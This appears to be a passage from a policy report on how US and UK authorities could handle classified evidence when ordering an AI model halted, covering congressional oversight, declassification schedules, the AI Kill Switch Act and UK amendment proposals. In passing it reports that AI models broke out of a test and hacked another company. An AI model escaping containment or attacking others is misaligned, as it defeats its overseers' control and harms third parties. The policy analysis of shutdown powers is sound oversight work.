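The intelligence committees of the House and Senate can read secret files, question officials in closed hearings and compare one case with another. Members need no security clearance, but their staff do. The law requires the President to keep the committees informed about intelligence activities. A halt order from a civilian agency isn't an intelligence activity, so the file may never reach them unless the order or a statute requires the agency to send it. In the Heron case, the agency sends it within seven days.

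A committee that hears only from the agency is as limited as a judge reading the evidence alone, so it should also question the developer's engineers. A committee led by the President's party may prefer not to ask questions. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the party's oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Members of both parties also started an AI caucus in the House, which plans to use contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of incidents. Those contacts can supply information quickly, but a caucus has no power to demand files.

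British ministers have been unclear about who in Parliament could read a secret order. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets ministers give companies directions for reasons of national security. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions even when they were redacted. The minister answered "Yes," but nine days later sent a letter that, Spencer complained, stated "something slightly different".

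### Declassifying the file over time

Executive Order 13526 directs officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. If they can't identify an earlier date or event, the usual period is ten years, and it can be as long as 25. By then nobody will be using Heron 3, and the people who could explain the test may have forgotten it.

Events are more useful than dates for deciding when to release withheld evidence. The agency can publish the maintenance trick once Larkfield and other developers have blocked it, and the 12 tasks once the testers stop using them. The message may have to stay secret for longer, but if the police arrest the gang and use the message at trial, there is little left to protect. The order schedules a review after 30 days, another after six months and then one every year. At each review, an official must release some of the evidence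 or write down what harm releasing it would still do.

Relying on the developer to request a declassification review is a poor substitute, because an agency can refuse the request if it has reviewed the same information in the past two years. If an order is issued in 2027 and the developer asks in the first week, when the agency is most likely to keep the information classified, the developer may have to wait until 2029 for another review.

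Agencies should also review the files of withdrawn orders. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) notes that when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". If the department ever restores the controls, Anthropic will want to know whether the evidence is the same.

### What AI bills provide for secret evidence

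Legislators in both countries have proposed powers to stop AI models, but few of the proposals deal with secret evidence. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department run classified tests of advanced systems and give developers formal reports on the risks it found. Such a report could serve as a gist of a test, though not of an intelligence report.

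Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) was still under negotiation in September, and nobody had published its text. The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Most of them are in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers those tabled up to 26 August.

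| Proposal | What it would allow | Reasons for the developer | Secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No requirement | No rule |
| Senate draft | The government blocks the release of unsafe models | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK "last-resort" clauses | A minister shuts down data centres or AI systems in an emergency | Written reasons in some cases | No rule |
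| UK AI Security Institute clause | The institute has unsafe systems suspended | Left to later regulations | No rule |
| UK vendor directions | A minister stops essential services from using a supplier's products | To the customer, unless national security prevents it | Reasons and consultation may be withheld |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, so the order would probably rest partly on classified evidence. But the bill has no rule on how much of that evidence the company may see. The company would have 48 hours from the order, not from the day it learned the reasons, to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. That court would have to rely on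 its own precedents, such as *Ralls*, to decide what the government had to disclose.

By contrast, the same bill requires notice and a hearing before the secretary can fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A shutdown could cost some companies more than the fine. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

It does reduce the need for secret evidence in one way. The secretary must find that an incident "has occurred" outside structured testing, so a held-out test could not trigger an order by itself. Evidence of a real incident is more likely to be in the developer's own logs. But the secretary might be unable to act on Heron 3 until somebody had attacked a hospital. The definition of an incident includes a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A government lawyer could argue that a tricked model does this, but the argument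 seems strained.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version of the "last-resort" clause with the support of the campaign group Control AI, according to Computer Weekly. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would require a minister to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days. The clause makes no exception for secret evidence, so a minister relying on it would be tempted to give reasons as vague as the bad gist. The operator's right to receive written reasons and go to the High Court seems to apply only when officials enforce the rules, for instance by closing premises, and not to the shutdown direction itself. In the version tabled in the Lords, an inserted paragraph has shifted the numbering, so the provision granting this right mistakenly refers to the paragraph on criminal penalties. A drafter could easily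 correct both faults.

The British government's clause on vendor directions has the most explicit wording. A minister must give reasons except "if or to the extent that" this would harm national security. The minister must therefore disclose whatever part is safe, which favours providing a gist. But the reasons go to the customer, such as a power company, and the minister may forbid the customer to reveal that the direction exists. The minister must normally consult the supplier first, but can skip this on national security grounds. An AI developer could therefore lose a customer without learning that the government was responsible.

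In October the government added a clause on inspecting and testing AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left about a day to scrutinise it. Rules on secret evidence are easy to miss in so little time, since they matter only once somebody uses the power.

### The cost, and a thinner procedure for emergencies

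As a rough guess, the Heron file would take five people about four hours each on the first day: the official, a lawyer, an analyst, a tester and someone who knows the classification rules. Retesting, answering Larkfield and rechecking the message might take another 20 to 25 working days of staff time over the fortnight. That is a small burden compared with closing a business, but the analyst who knows enough to write the gist is probably the one tracking the gang, and writing it would take time away from that work.

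If the gang had already begun its attack and was locking up one hospital's records every hour, four more hospitals would lose access to their records during four hours of drafting. A demanding procedure can also make officials less candid in writing. If they expect a judge to read every objection, they may raise their doubts by telephone instead, and the file will then show less doubt than they had.

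Officials can also avoid a burdensome procedure by making a request instead of issuing an order. Lau, Frame and Lennett reported that the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. A request is quicker and gentler than an order, and a company may welcome it. But it leaves no formal decision for a court to review, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

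A shorter procedure for emergencies would require at the outset only the records that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. The official saves a copy of the evidence and signs one page stating the time, the danger, the conduct to stop and the items she relied on. This takes perhaps 15 minutes. The gist follows within a day, and the table of claims, the access list and the conditions for lifting the order follow within three. If the agency misses that deadline, the order lapses and the agency cannot issue another emergency order on the same evidence. Otherwise, it could keep a model offline indefinitely by signing a new page every three days.
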